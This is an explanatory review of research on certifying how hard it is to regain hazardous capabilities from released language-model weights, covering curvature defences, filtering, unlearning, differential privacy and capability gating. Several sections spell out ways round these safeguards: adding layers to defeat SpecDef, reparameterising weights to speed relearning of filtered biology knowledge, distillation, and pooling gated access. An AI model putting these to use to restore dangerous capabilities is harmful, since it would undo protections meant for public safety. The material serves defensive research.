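Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the effort of regaining a capability from a released language model. Researchers can alter a model so that ordinary fine-tuning ruins it instead of teaching it anything, but they have also proved that an informed attacker can undo this by making the model a few times larger. The same researchers proved that removing all information about a harmful task doesn't by itself make recovery slow. A useful bound would have to assume limits on the attacker's computation, data or methods, and a developer who publishes weights can enforce very few such limits.

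### Recovery time

The first thing to settle is what the bound measures. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues count training steps. Take the released weights, an attack A and a loss ε low enough to count as success. The recovery time is then

τ(A) = the first step at which the expected loss on the attacker's data is ε or less

If the attack never regains the capability, τ(A) is infinite. The expectation averages over the random choices within the attack, such as the order of the training examples. A certificate is a proved lower bound on τ(A) that the developer calculates from some property of the released model. It must hold for the fastest attack in the stated family, because the attacker chooses which attack to run.

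The filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* shows how much the choice of attacks can matter. When Rosati, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned it at a low learning rate (the setting that scales the size of each step), it still scored well below 60% on WMDP's biology questions after 510 steps. At three times that rate, it passed 60% after an average of 126 steps. A certificate of 500 steps might have been correct for the slower attack, but it would have given the developer no useful information about the faster one. Deciding which attacks to include is difficult, and Casper and colleagues list evaluation under realistic tampering among the field's open problems.

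Steps are also an imperfect measure of effort. The definition excludes any work the attacker does before training starts, and a step costs more in a larger model. A developer who wants a bound in dollars has to account for both.

### Why high curvature slows training

A developer could lengthen recovery by releasing weights that are a bad starting point for training. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues considered three ways to do this. The first is to find weights where training gets stuck at a high loss, but such traps seem to be rare in large networks, finding them is computationally intractable, and an attacker can escape them with a little random noise. The second is to move the weights far from any that perform the harmful task. This has worked poorly because a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks. The remaining option relies on curvature, which is how quickly the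 slope of the loss changes as the weights move.

Suppose the loss along one direction is ½*hw*², where *h* is the curvature and *w* is the distance from the best value. The slope is *hw*, so a gradient step with learning rate η changes *w* to (1 − η*h*)*w*. If *h* is 1, a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum in one step. If *h* is a million, the same learning rate multiplies the distance by almost a million. Any learning rate above 2/*h* overshoots the minimum and ends up farther from it than before.

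A real model has billions of directions, and plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for all of them. Suppose one direction has a curvature of a million, and the direction that matters for the harmful skill has a curvature of 1. The steep direction keeps the learning rate below 0.000002. At that rate, moving the skill halfway to its target takes about 350,000 steps. Computers also store weights with limited precision, so very small updates can have no effect. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues report that many language models fail to learn when the learning rate is below about 0.000001, and they want to force the attacker's learning rate below that level.

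They also need the model to keep working. A tiny model might multiply its input by one weight, *u*, and then by another, *v*. It gives the same outputs when both weights are 1 as when *u* is 1,000 and *v* is 0.001, because only the product matters. But with a squared-error loss and an input of 1, the curvature of the loss along *v* is *u*², which is 1 in the first version and a million in the second, so the two versions respond differently to training.

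The method, SpecDef, does this to whole layers. It picks a few layers, finds the directions in which each one amplifies its input most, and multiplies that amplification by a large number α. It then adds a layer next to each modified layer to cancel the change. The developer applies SpecDef once, before release, which takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

In the main test, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already undergone unlearning. Without SpecDef, it regained a biology score of 60% within 26 to 120 steps on average, depending on the learning rate. With α at 10,000, every run at all five learning rates broke down, meaning that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, doubled. This happened after 13 steps or fewer on average, with biology scores of roughly 20%. The researchers count this as a success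 for the defender because the attacker gets a damaged model. Before any attack, scores on general benchmarks stayed within about one percentage point of the original's, even with α at a billion. Three optimisers designed to adjust for curvature also failed once α was large enough.

Smaller values of α can make harmful fine-tuning faster. In a test of refusals, fine-tuning the unprotected model on harmful data at the lowest learning rate took 293 steps to reach the target. With α at 1,000, it took 33 steps, although at least one of the three runs damaged the model. Raising the curvature also makes the slopes steeper, which speeds up learning if the steps don't overshoot.

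The standard results connecting curvature to training time are about the worst case. They give a number of steps that is enough for any loss with a given maximum curvature, and that number grows with the curvature. They don't show that a particular model needs that many steps, so they can't certify a minimum effort for regaining a capability. If the harmful skill lay along the steep direction in the example above, a model trained with a learning rate of one in a million would learn it in a single step.

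Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, therefore try both to raise the curvature and to place the released weights on a plateau, where the slope of the loss is so small that an ordinary step makes little progress. They report strong resistance to harmful fine-tuning and to relearning after unlearning, with most of the model's usefulness and trainability intact. But Rosati, Zeng and colleagues had warned that naively flattening the loss would probably fail, because an attacker on flat ground can safely take larger steps. Combining a plateau with high curvature might avoid this, if the curvature still penalizes large steps. The combination is worth testing against attackers who know about it, but this argument doesn't establish a lower bound on their effort.

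Another drawback of SpecDef is that it obstructs all training, not just the harmful kind. A hospital that wanted to adapt the model to its own records would have the same trouble as an attacker. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggested linking the altered directions to particular kinds of data, so that only training on those would be slow. The same group took this up in *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety* (2026). A finite-sample guarantee allows for the developer having only a limited number of examples of that data. According to Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, the guarantees in this line of work hold under specified assumptions about the attack, so they don't cover an attacker who doesn't meet those assumptions.

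### How an informed attacker gets round it

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also proved a limit on their own approach. A layer that amplifies by a million produces extreme curvature, but three layers that each amplify by 100 have the same combined effect, since 100 × 100 × 100 is a million. An attacker who understands the defence can therefore spread the amplification over more layers. In the theorem, M is the largest amplification in any of the model's *n* layers. By adding at most (*k* − 1)*n* layers, the attacker can reduce the largest amplification to the *k*th root of M:

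| Layers in place of each original layer (*k*) | Largest amplification if M is a million | Largest amplification if M is a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 10 | 100 |

If the defender squares the amplification, from a million to a trillion, the attacker only has to double the number of layers, from three to six, to bring it back down to 100. The defender can't win by choosing a larger amplification, because the attacker's model grows only with the logarithm of the amplification.

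They tested this on SmolLM2-360M, a small model that lost its refusals within ten steps of fine-tuning without extra protection. With SpecDef applied to every layer, restoring fast training required a model about 4 times as large when α was 100,000, 6 times as large at a million and 10 times as large at ten million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. That is a small inconvenience with a model this size. With a model of 70 billion parameters, a tenfold increase would mean renting several servers, which is a more serious obstacle but wouldn't stop a government or a well-funded company.

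A second theorem makes it unlikely that a developer could raise the curvature by some other route that this attack doesn't reach. If the inputs are bounded and the parts of the network between the weight matrices don't amplify signals much, which is roughly true of standard designs, only changes to the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues conclude that controlling the speed of convergence can't provide security against a capable attacker, though they think it is worth doing to guard against accidents.

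Even for SpecDef, the only proved bound on the effort of a successful attack is an upper one. The theorem shows that the extra layers are enough to restore fast training. It doesn't rule out an easier attack, so it can't guarantee that an attacker will need a model four times as large. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues think easier general attacks are unlikely, partly because simple rescaling and rounding wrecked the model when they tried them. But they didn't try to disguise SpecDef, and they acknowledge that an attacker who recognises it could reverse it directly.

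### No information, and recovery in one step

Removing harmful information from a model doesn't guarantee that recovery will be slow, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved in October 2026. Filtering and much of unlearning rely on the reasoning that if nothing about the task is left in the model, an attacker should have to teach it everything.

They measure information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing doesn't help in guessing another. A filtered model can have zero mutual information with the harmful dataset, meaning that its weights are independent of which harmful examples the developer left out. An unlearned model can have zero mutual information between its internal activity and the right answers, so that no probe of that activity could do better than guessing. That is a much stronger condition than a score at chance on WMDP or the failure of one linear probe.

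Their counterexample is the one-weight model described earlier, f(X) = *a*X, released with *a* = 0. Its output is 0 whether X is +1 or −1, so seeing the output doesn't help anyone guess the right answer, and the mutual information is zero. Yet one gradient step takes the loss from ½ to zero, so the recovery time is 1 for any success threshold in between. Perfect filtering could produce the same release if the developer started with *a* = 0 and trained only a separate set of weights, on safe data, so that the harmful examples never affected anything. A certificate based on mutual information alone has to give the same lower bound on recovery time for every model with zero mutual information. Because this model is one of them, the bound can't exceed one step, which is too low to offer any protection.

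No language model is this simple, and one might not recover in a single step, but the result implies that any slowness must have a cause other than the missing information.

An experiment with Pythia-160M, a small language model, comes closer to a realistic case. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues attached a few extra layers to the model and trained them to sort news stories into four topics. They then set one of these layers to zero, which made the output the same for every story. When they retrained only that layer, accuracy typically passed 70% after one step. The layers on either side were still trained for the task, which made recovery easy, but an audit of the output before retraining would have found no information about the topic.

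They then weakened the signal that reaches the blank layer, without changing the released model's outputs. With the signal at a fiftieth of its original strength, recovery took about 306 steps, and with a slightly weaker signal it didn't happen within 500. This apparent tamper resistance depended on the attacker's learning rate, and raising that rate by the right amount reproduces the original fast recovery step for step.

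A model can also keep all the information about a harmful example and still take as long to retrain as one that never saw it. Suppose a model's output is just its weight, which starts at 0. It trains with a learning rate of ½ on one harmful example, labelled +1 or −1, and then on ten safe examples labelled 0. The harmful example moves the weight to ½ or −½, and each safe example halves it, leaving about 0.0005 or −0.0005. The sign still reveals the harmful label with certainty, so the weight has kept all the information. An attacker who retrains the model on the harmful example with a learning rate of 0.1 needs 19 steps to bring the loss down to 0.01, the same number as for a model that never saw the example. Without the ten safe examples, the attacker would need 12. In experiments on Pythia-160M, recovery also tended to be faster when the harmful material came later in training, although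 the effect was small on one of the two tasks.

The general result behind these examples applies to more than mutual information. Many changes to a network's weights leave its outputs the same, as with *u* and *v* above, but change how fast it trains. If a developer bases a certificate on a measurement that such changes don't affect, the certificate has to hold for every version of the model that the changes could produce, including the one that trains fastest. WMDP scores and output probabilities are measurements of this kind, because they depend only on the model's outputs. Behavioural tests alone, however thorough, therefore can't certify a longer recovery time than that of the fastest-training model with the same behaviour.

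Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tested this on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, after making it unlearn two of four news topics. It took an average of 252 steps to relearn them, while a model that had never been taught any of the four learned them in 75. The second model isn't a proper reference, though, because it was also much worse on the two topics the unlearned model had kept (34% accuracy compared with 96%). When the researchers changed the parameters of one unlearned copy without changing its outputs, its recovery time fell from 280 steps to 25, although this was a single run.

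### The re-test of Deep Ignorance

The same paper applies this idea to the best-known evidence for filtering, the 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*, which had resisted about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the one with the stronger filter on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions, keeping 100 others for testing. Each run lasted 293 steps, enough to cover almost every training question once, and they repeated it with three random orderings of the questions. They also fine-tuned versions of both models whose parameters they had changed without altering the outputs. They chose a change that speeds up training for the filtered model and one that slows it down for the unfiltered model.

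| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median steps to first reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, changed to train faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, changed to train slower | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Without extra data or training, the change raised the filtered model's score on the training questions from 58.5% to 69.3%, matching the unfiltered model. The slowed unfiltered model looked more resistant than the filtered one, even though nothing had been removed from its training data.

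Early in their paper, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues call the original resistance results "simply artifacts of the parameterization" and say that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once this is taken into account. Later they limit the conclusion to the runs and budget they tested, and say that filtering can still slow an attack. The evidence supports the later, narrower claim much better than the earlier one.

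The paper argues that a model's resistance is its recovery time in whichever version trains fastest. But the re-test compares a sped-up filtered model with an unfiltered model in its original form. It omits the most important comparison, which is with a sped-up unfiltered model. If the same kind of change also speeds up the unfiltered model, the gap between the two models would open again.

The re-test also trained on exam questions, whereas the original attack used hazardous documents. A model can gain points on exam questions by learning how they work. The filtered model's 45.3% on held-out questions is no better than O'Brien and colleagues got by always picking the longest answer. It caught up completely on the training questions, but accuracy there partly measures memory for answers it has just seen. On the held-out questions it was still six points behind. With only 100 of these questions,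 chance alone gives each score a standard error of about five points, and repeating the runs on the same questions doesn't reduce this. So it's hard to say whether the filtered model had caught up on them, or how much the change had helped.

The short budget matters more because the attack did not clearly succeed. A score of 54% on a multiple-choice test is not obviously a dangerous capability. If an attacker could get one in 293 steps, they would have no reason to continue, and the 10,000 steps in the original tests would be irrelevant. The re-test can't show whether, over a longer attack, the filtered model would stall for lack of facts while the unfiltered one kept improving, or the two would converge.

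All the runs used plain gradient descent on small batches, with one learning rate. Changing the parameters alters how far each part of the network moves per step, much as a different optimiser would, so some of the original gap may have arisen because this learning rate suited the unfiltered model better. Adam, the kind of optimiser most people use for language models, adjusts the step for each weight automatically, so the effect could well be smaller with it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues say that other optimisers need their own analysis.

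Still, the re-test shows that a developer can't present a recovery time measured with one optimiser on one version of the weights as a property of the model. The 126-step recovery at a higher learning rate supports the same conclusion without any change of parameters. The re-test does less to weaken the evidence that the knowledge was mostly absent, because it offers no other explanation for the filtered models' unchanged scores after fine-tuning on Wikipedia.

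### What a certificate would still need

The simplest lower bound would limit the attacker's progress per step. If the loss starts at 2, the attacker needs it to reach 0.5, and no step can reduce it by more than 0.0001, then recovery takes at least 15,000 steps. The per-step limit is hard to prove because it has to hold at every set of weights an attack could pass through, not just the released ones, since a model's features change as it trains. A certificate needs a maximum on progress per step, but Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove a minimum, which shows that certain attacks are fast.

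No such maximum can exist unless the certificate also restricts the optimiser. Otherwise, an attacker with suitable weights from elsewhere could copy them over the released ones and count that as a single step. A developer can't restrict what people do with weights they have downloaded, but a company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers chooses the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of steps. A bound for one narrow family of attacks could be useful there, and Nguyen and colleagues tested their method in that setting, among others. For open weights, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues mention hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running. That would help only if the model couldn't run on other chips.

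If the developer can't restrict the optimiser, the bound has to be on total computation. That bound can't exceed the computation needed to get the capability without the released weights. The attacker could train a model from scratch, or start from somebody else's unprotected open-weight model. They could also distil the released model by training a new network to copy its outputs. Distillation is a problem for any defence that leaves the outputs unchanged, since the new network would be as easy to train as any other. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues exclude attackers who can afford to distil a model or train one from scratch. This assumption is reasonable, but it makes the certificate a claim about attackers' budgets, and computation gets cheaper every year.

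Limits on data look more promising in one respect, because removing information can provide a guarantee when the attacker has no other source for it. Suppose a developer removes every document that contains a random ten-digit code. If nothing else in the training data depends on the code and the attacker has no copy of it, no amount of fine-tuning, with any optimiser, can make the model more likely to produce the code than a blind guess. The counterexample with one weight doesn't contradict this, since the attacker's data supplied the answers there. But the argument works only for facts that nobody could infer or look up. Most of virology is published, and a good enough model can work out some of the rest.

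Differential privacy does not require restricting the optimiser, but its bound is relative to a reference model, and the problem of bounding the effort of regaining the capability from that model remains unsolved.

Cryptographers face a similar difficulty, because it is extremely hard to prove that every possible method of breaking a code takes a long time. They usually assume instead that some well-studied problem is hard, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, and prove that anyone who could break the code efficiently could also solve that problem. If the assumption is true, the conclusion covers even methods of attack that nobody has thought of yet. A similar proof about regaining a capability would, under its assumption, cover gradient descent along with every other method.

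Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggest this direction and name functional encryption as one possibility. It lets the holder of a particular key learn the result of one permitted computation on encrypted data, but nothing else about the data. Applied to a language model, it might let people run the model without being able to read or retrain its weights. But anyone who could run the model could also train another model on its outputs. A proof of this kind would also cover only what an attacker gets from the weights, so it wouldn't rule out someone with enough biology papers and computing power teaching the same subject to a different model.

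## What would a guarantee cost in usefulness?

Differential privacy makes a language model considerably less useful, at least when it covers all of pretraining. VaultGemma, which was pretrained this way, answers little more than a quarter as many trivia questions correctly as an ordinary model of about the same size. A guarantee for one dangerous subject might reduce usefulness less overall but more in neighbouring fields such as medicine. Nobody seems to have built a language model with such a guarantee, so its effect on usefulness is still a matter of argument.

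### Why noise is expensive

DP-SGD adds noise once per batch, to the sum of the clipped gradients, and then divides by the batch size. A larger batch therefore leaves less noise in the average without shrinking the part of the gradient that the examples share. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the term "noise-batch ratio" for the amount of noise left in the average. When gradients are clipped to length 1, this ratio equals the noise multiplier divided by the batch size.

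For VaultGemma, that is 0.614 divided by about 518,000, or roughly 0.0000012 for each weight. This sounds negligible, but the model has a billion weights, and the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of their number. It comes to about 0.04, while the averaged gradient can't be longer than 1 and is usually much shorter. With a batch of 1,024, the noise would have a length of about 19 and would bury the gradient. (A smaller batch would need somewhat less noise for the same ε, but not hundreds of times less.)

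Large batches use a lot of computation. The usual estimate of the operations in a training run is

6 × parameters × batch size × tokens per sequence × steps

In ordinary training, many steps with small batches work about as well as fewer steps with larger ones, up to a point, so a developer has little reason to use enormous batches. With DP, small batches are too noisy, so the developer needs large ones to average out the noise, and this uses computation that could have gone into a larger model.

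More data also helps, because each example then enters fewer batches. A larger batch size has the opposite effect, which weakens the privacy guarantee unless the developer adds more noise. McKenna and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that enlarging the batch stops helping much at around N√(ε/T), where N is the number of examples and T is the number of steps.

### How data, computation and ε trade off

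To measure these effects, McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words, with up to 778 million parameters and at 18 levels of noise. They then estimated the best model a developer could train with a given amount of data, computation and privacy.

Suppose a developer has one 512-token sequence from each of 10 million people and wants ε = 4. The estimated loss stops improving at 2.81, after about 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations. A loss of 2.81 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 17 possible tokens. More computation would hardly help. The developer can only loosen the guarantee or find more people:

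| People | ε | Operations at which gains level off | Loss | Equivalent choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.81 | 17 tokens |
| 10 million | 64 | 4.4 × 10²² | 1.66 | 5 tokens |
| 100 million | 4 | 4.4 × 10²² | 1.66 | 5 tokens |
| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 2.26 | 10 tokens |
| 1 billion | 1 | 8.5 × 10²² | 1.36 | 4 tokens |

The second and third rows have the same loss and the same recommended training run, with 330 million parameters, 49,000 steps and batches of about 880,000 sequences. The rule of thumb gives a similar batch size for the third row, about 900,000. Ten times as much data compensates for reducing ε from 64 to 4. Both runs need over 100 times as much computation as the first. An ε of 64 provides practically no guarantee, since e^64 is a number with 28 digits.

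A developer can't recover most of the lost usefulness by accepting a weaker guarantee against a dangerous capability. In these experiments, the best balance between model size and training text under a very weak guarantee (ε = 1,000) was closer to the best balance at ε = 1 than to the best balance for ordinary training.

The best private models are also small. For a training run of 10²² operations, McKenna and colleagues recommend about 100 million parameters with DP, compared with about 10 billion without it. For ε between 1 and 10, a good private run uses roughly 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter, while the usual recommendation for ordinary training is 20.

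VaultGemma was trained on about 53,000 tokens per parameter, counting repeats. Under the ordinary rule for balancing model size and training data, the same computation could have trained a non-private model with around 50 billion parameters. This comparison somewhat overstates what was lost, because developers often choose a smaller model that costs less to run and train it for much longer than the rule recommends.

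The figures in the table are estimates. Every main experiment used batches of 1,024, and McKenna and colleagues calculated what larger batches would do by assuming that only the noise-batch ratio matters. In a check on their smallest model, smaller batches did better than larger ones at the same ratio when the noise was heavy, and they couldn't fully explain why. The approach still seems to work in practice, since the technical report *VaultGemma* describes a modified version that predicted that model's final loss to within 1%.

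Theory leaves some room for improvement. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) proves that, in two idealised language-learning tasks, differential privacy need not slow the rate at which performance improves with more data, provided δ is not too small. But these rates ignore constant factors, so a private learner could improve at the same rate as a non-private one and still need a thousand times as much data.

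### VaultGemma's scores

VaultGemma's developers compared it with Gemma 3 1B, which they treat as its non-private counterpart, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, from 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia without answer options) | about 0 | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
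| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 25 | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| ARC-E (easier school science) | 25 | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| ARC-C (harder school science) | 25 | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 50 | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50 | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |

The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is largest on trivia, at 28.5 percentage points, and smallest on social situations, at about 3. On the harder science questions, VaultGemma scores barely above chance. GPT-2's score on those questions may be a mistake, because it is higher than Gemma 3's, even though Gemma 3 scores well above GPT-2 on every other test given to both.

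Google's announcement, also called *VaultGemma*, puts the model's usefulness at the level of non-private models from about five years earlier. That seems fair, though perhaps slightly generous. VaultGemma does better than GPT-2 on trivia but worse at choosing plausible endings and on physical common sense, and GPT-2 was six years old when VaultGemma came out. Privacy probably doesn't explain all of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, since Gemma 3 is a later generation with a newer training recipe.

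Private pretraining doesn't appear to have moved to larger models since. When Google released VaultGemma's weights in September 2025, it said in the model card that, as far as it knew, this was the largest open model pretrained with DP. Sinha still used VaultGemma in a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, to show that DP works at production scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open model that Moonshot partly filtered for hacking, has about 3,000 times as many parameters as VaultGemma. Nobody knows whether the scaling laws would hold at that size.

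### Factual accuracy

Multiple-choice tests don't show what happens when a model writes freely. Ramesh and colleagues gave models the titles of Wikipedia articles and had them write the articles. An automated checker then split each text into separate claims and compared them with the real article. These are the average percentages of claims that the checker accepted:

| Articles | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 XL |
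|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, created after 2020 | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| AI, mostly recent products and models | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Random articles from an older collection | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

On the science articles, VaultGemma did about as well as GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model mentioned above, which came out before any of the articles existed. VaultGemma had probably seen the articles in training, as had Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data but has twice as many parameters. Articles from after 2020 can describe older science, so GPT-2 XL had some relevant knowledge. But both of the newer non-private models scored about 11 points higher than VaultGemma, so the training data seem to have contained information that VaultGemma didn't learn.

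On the AI articles, VaultGemma kept nearly two-thirds of Gemma 3's lead over GPT-2 XL, compared with less than a twentieth on science. Repetition may explain the difference, since thousands of web pages discuss a popular chatbot but far fewer discuss follicular drug delivery, one of the science topics. This would fit the earlier experiment, in which GPT-2 learned only facts that recurred many times when it was trained with noise. Much of the knowledge a specialist wants is probably also discussed on relatively few pages.

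The scores are better for comparing models than for judging how accurate any one of them is. The checker counts a true claim as wrong if the article doesn't support it, and human annotators sometimes disagreed with the checker. But the annotators also found more unsupported claims when a different model, GPT-J, had undergone private fine-tuning.

### Flatter output distributions

Ramesh and colleagues suggest that DP increases false statements partly by flattening a model's output distribution. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives "Paris" 90% after "The capital of France is", it will usually be right. If DP's noise lowers that to 40% and spreads the rest over other cities, the model will name a wrong city more often, and may then continue as if that answer were correct.

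They measured this in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, after fine-tuning it on new Wikipedia articles with and without DP. One measure was the smallest number of tokens that together had 90% of the probability. The other was the effective vocabulary, which is 8 if the model spreads its probability evenly over 8 tokens. Both were higher with DP, and rose further when they lowered ε from 16 to 8.

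Noise can produce false statements directly, as an experiment with a toy model showed. The model chose each word using only the word before it, based on counts of which words followed which in 200 training statements about people, foods and places. Of 25,000 possible statements, 2,000 counted as true. Adding more noise to the counts made the model produce more false statements, because the noise gave some probability to word pairs that had never occurred in the training statements.

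Flattening by itself need not change which answer the model ranks highest. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, keeps the options in the same order, but DP can change it. For the GPT-J models, the order and the rate of false statements stayed largely the same on text from the original pretraining. On the new articles, the order shifted and false statements became more common.

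This explanation is plausible, but the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. A model that hasn't learned a fact should be unsure of it, so the flatter distributions may partly result from learning less. Ramesh and colleagues also didn't measure VaultGemma's distributions.

Their work also suggests that the scaling laws could understate how much private training reduces a model's usefulness. Those laws predict loss, the average error in predicting text. The privately fine-tuned GPT-J often predicted the science articles better than the non-private version, but made fewer correct claims when it wrote its own articles. A developer could meet a target for loss and still have a model that gets more facts wrong.

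### A guarantee for one subject

VaultGemma's training adds noise to everything the model learns, including grammar and cooking. A guarantee that covered only virology would need noise only in the steps that train on virology text.

Related methods already exist for private information. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) describes selective differential privacy, in which a rule marks the sensitive parts of each record and the guarantee covers only those parts, which preserves more of the model's usefulness. The secret protection method of Ganesh and colleagues also performed significantly better than DP-SGD on the full dataset.

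Nobody seems to have measured how much usefulness a model would lose under a guarantee covering a whole subject. Filtering gives a rough idea, because a domain-level guarantee with a small ε allows little more learning than deleting the data. When O'Brien and colleagues removed 8% to 9% of documents to keep out hazardous biology, their models did no worse overall on general tests outside biology. So a guarantee for virology might well reduce usefulness only slightly on average.

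In neighbouring fields, though, it could reduce the model's usefulness more than VaultGemma's guarantee does. Suppose 10,000 documents explain how antiviral drugs work. If the guarantee applies to each sequence separately, each document can influence the model slightly, and together they can teach it a good deal. If the developer instead counts them all as virology and protects virology as one unit, all 10,000 together can have only as much influence as one sequence had before. A doctor using the model would then have to rely on whatever it had learned about antivirals from other text.

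A guarantee would probably harm a model's knowledge of uncommon subjects most. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) argues from a theoretical analysis that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more on rare examples than on typical ones, because a model has to memorise fine details to get the rare ones right. Plenty of permitted medical text might cover a common treatment, while nearly everything about a rare viral disease might be in the protected set.

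That is an argument, and the size of the effect is unknown. It depends on where the developer draws the boundary.

### Different limits for different users

A provider that keeps a model's weights private may not need DP. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that DP-SGD protects against someone who has the weights, whereas users of a deployed model see only its outputs. The provider can also give a virologist more access than it gives anonymous users, so restrictions on the public don't have to limit the virologist's work.

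Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, do this within a single set of weights. A language model processes text partly by multiplying its internal activity by large tables of numbers. They rewrote 84 of these tables in Qwen3-1.7B so that each had ten settings, from full strength down to a much reduced version, and trained the model to keep working at the lower settings. Each restriction lowers the settings of a few tables, such as four for biology. The server applies the right restrictions when a user sends a request.

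If a user is under two restrictions, each table takes the lower of the two settings. Vanagas and colleagues prove that the combination suppresses a dangerous subject at least as well as either restriction alone, provided that lowering a setting never raises the model's accuracy. However, 383 of the 2,016 changes they measured did raise it. They still say that security approximately composes, because combining restrictions never weakened the suppression by more than 2.4 percentage points in tests on questions they hadn't used to choose the restrictions, and none of the decreases was statistically significant.

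The usefulness lost to each of two restrictions alone doesn't put any useful limit on the loss when both are applied. Suppose a model answers a question correctly as long as the right answer scores higher than the others, and its lead is 1. One restriction reduces the lead by 0.6, leaving 0.4, so the model still answers correctly. A second restriction alone has the same effect. With both, the lead is −0.2 and the answer is wrong. If every question were like this, the model would answer all of them correctly under either restriction alone and none correctly under both.

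These are the percentage points of accuracy that Qwen3-1.7B lost on the held-out questions. The first three subjects are from WMDP, and a negative number means that accuracy rose:

| Restriction | Biology | Chemistry | Computer security | Related subjects | Unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Computer security | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −1.9 |
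| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

The restrictions were weak and not very selective. The biology restriction reduced accuracy from about 65% to 61% and affected chemistry more than biology. The computer security restriction didn't suppress its subject at all. With all three restrictions, the model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

The loss from combining restrictions was much clearer in another small model, SmolLM2-1.7B. No single restriction changed accuracy on unrelated subjects, such as philosophy and history, by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points.

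The method assumes that users can only send queries and read the answers. Vanagas and colleagues say that it doesn't withstand changes to the weights, so it doesn't protect open-weight models. Users can also pool their answers, so a user with access to biology and another with access to chemistry can get both.

Even for queries, the guarantee covers only average accuracy on chosen test questions. A model could score at chance on average and still answer one dangerous question perfectly. The inequality in differential privacy covers every possible outcome, including rare ones. Vanagas and colleagues leave open how to turn their average into a worst-case guarantee of that kind.

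### The costs side by side

The usefulness losses in this table come from different models and tests, so they can't be compared directly. A small loss can also mean that a method removes very little.

| Approach | What it guarantees | Against whom | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Nothing proved | In practice, people without the weights who make little effort to get round it | Little computation, but no figure for usefulness comparable with those below |
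| Filtering | Removed documents have no influence on the model, though other text may teach the same things | Anyone, including people who hold the weights | No overall loss on general tests outside biology in one study, although more than half of the documents its filter caught were harmless |
| Gradient masking | Nothing proved, but relearning was slow in tests on small models | The fine-tuning attacks that its developers tried | About 5% to 6% slower learning on general subjects |
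| Certified unlearning | The edited model is nearly indistinguishable from one that never saw the deleted data | Anyone who holds the edited weights but not the originals | In one image test, 32 passes through the data compared with 34 for retraining; for pretraining data in large language models, full retraining |
| DP for each sequence | One sequence changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ | Anyone who holds the weights, with unlimited computing power | VaultGemma scored 11.2% on trivia compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, and 39.5% compared with 50.4% for factual accuracy on recent science articles |
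| DP for a whole subject | The same bound for all the labelled text on that subject together | Anyone who holds the weights, with unlimited computing power | Not measured |
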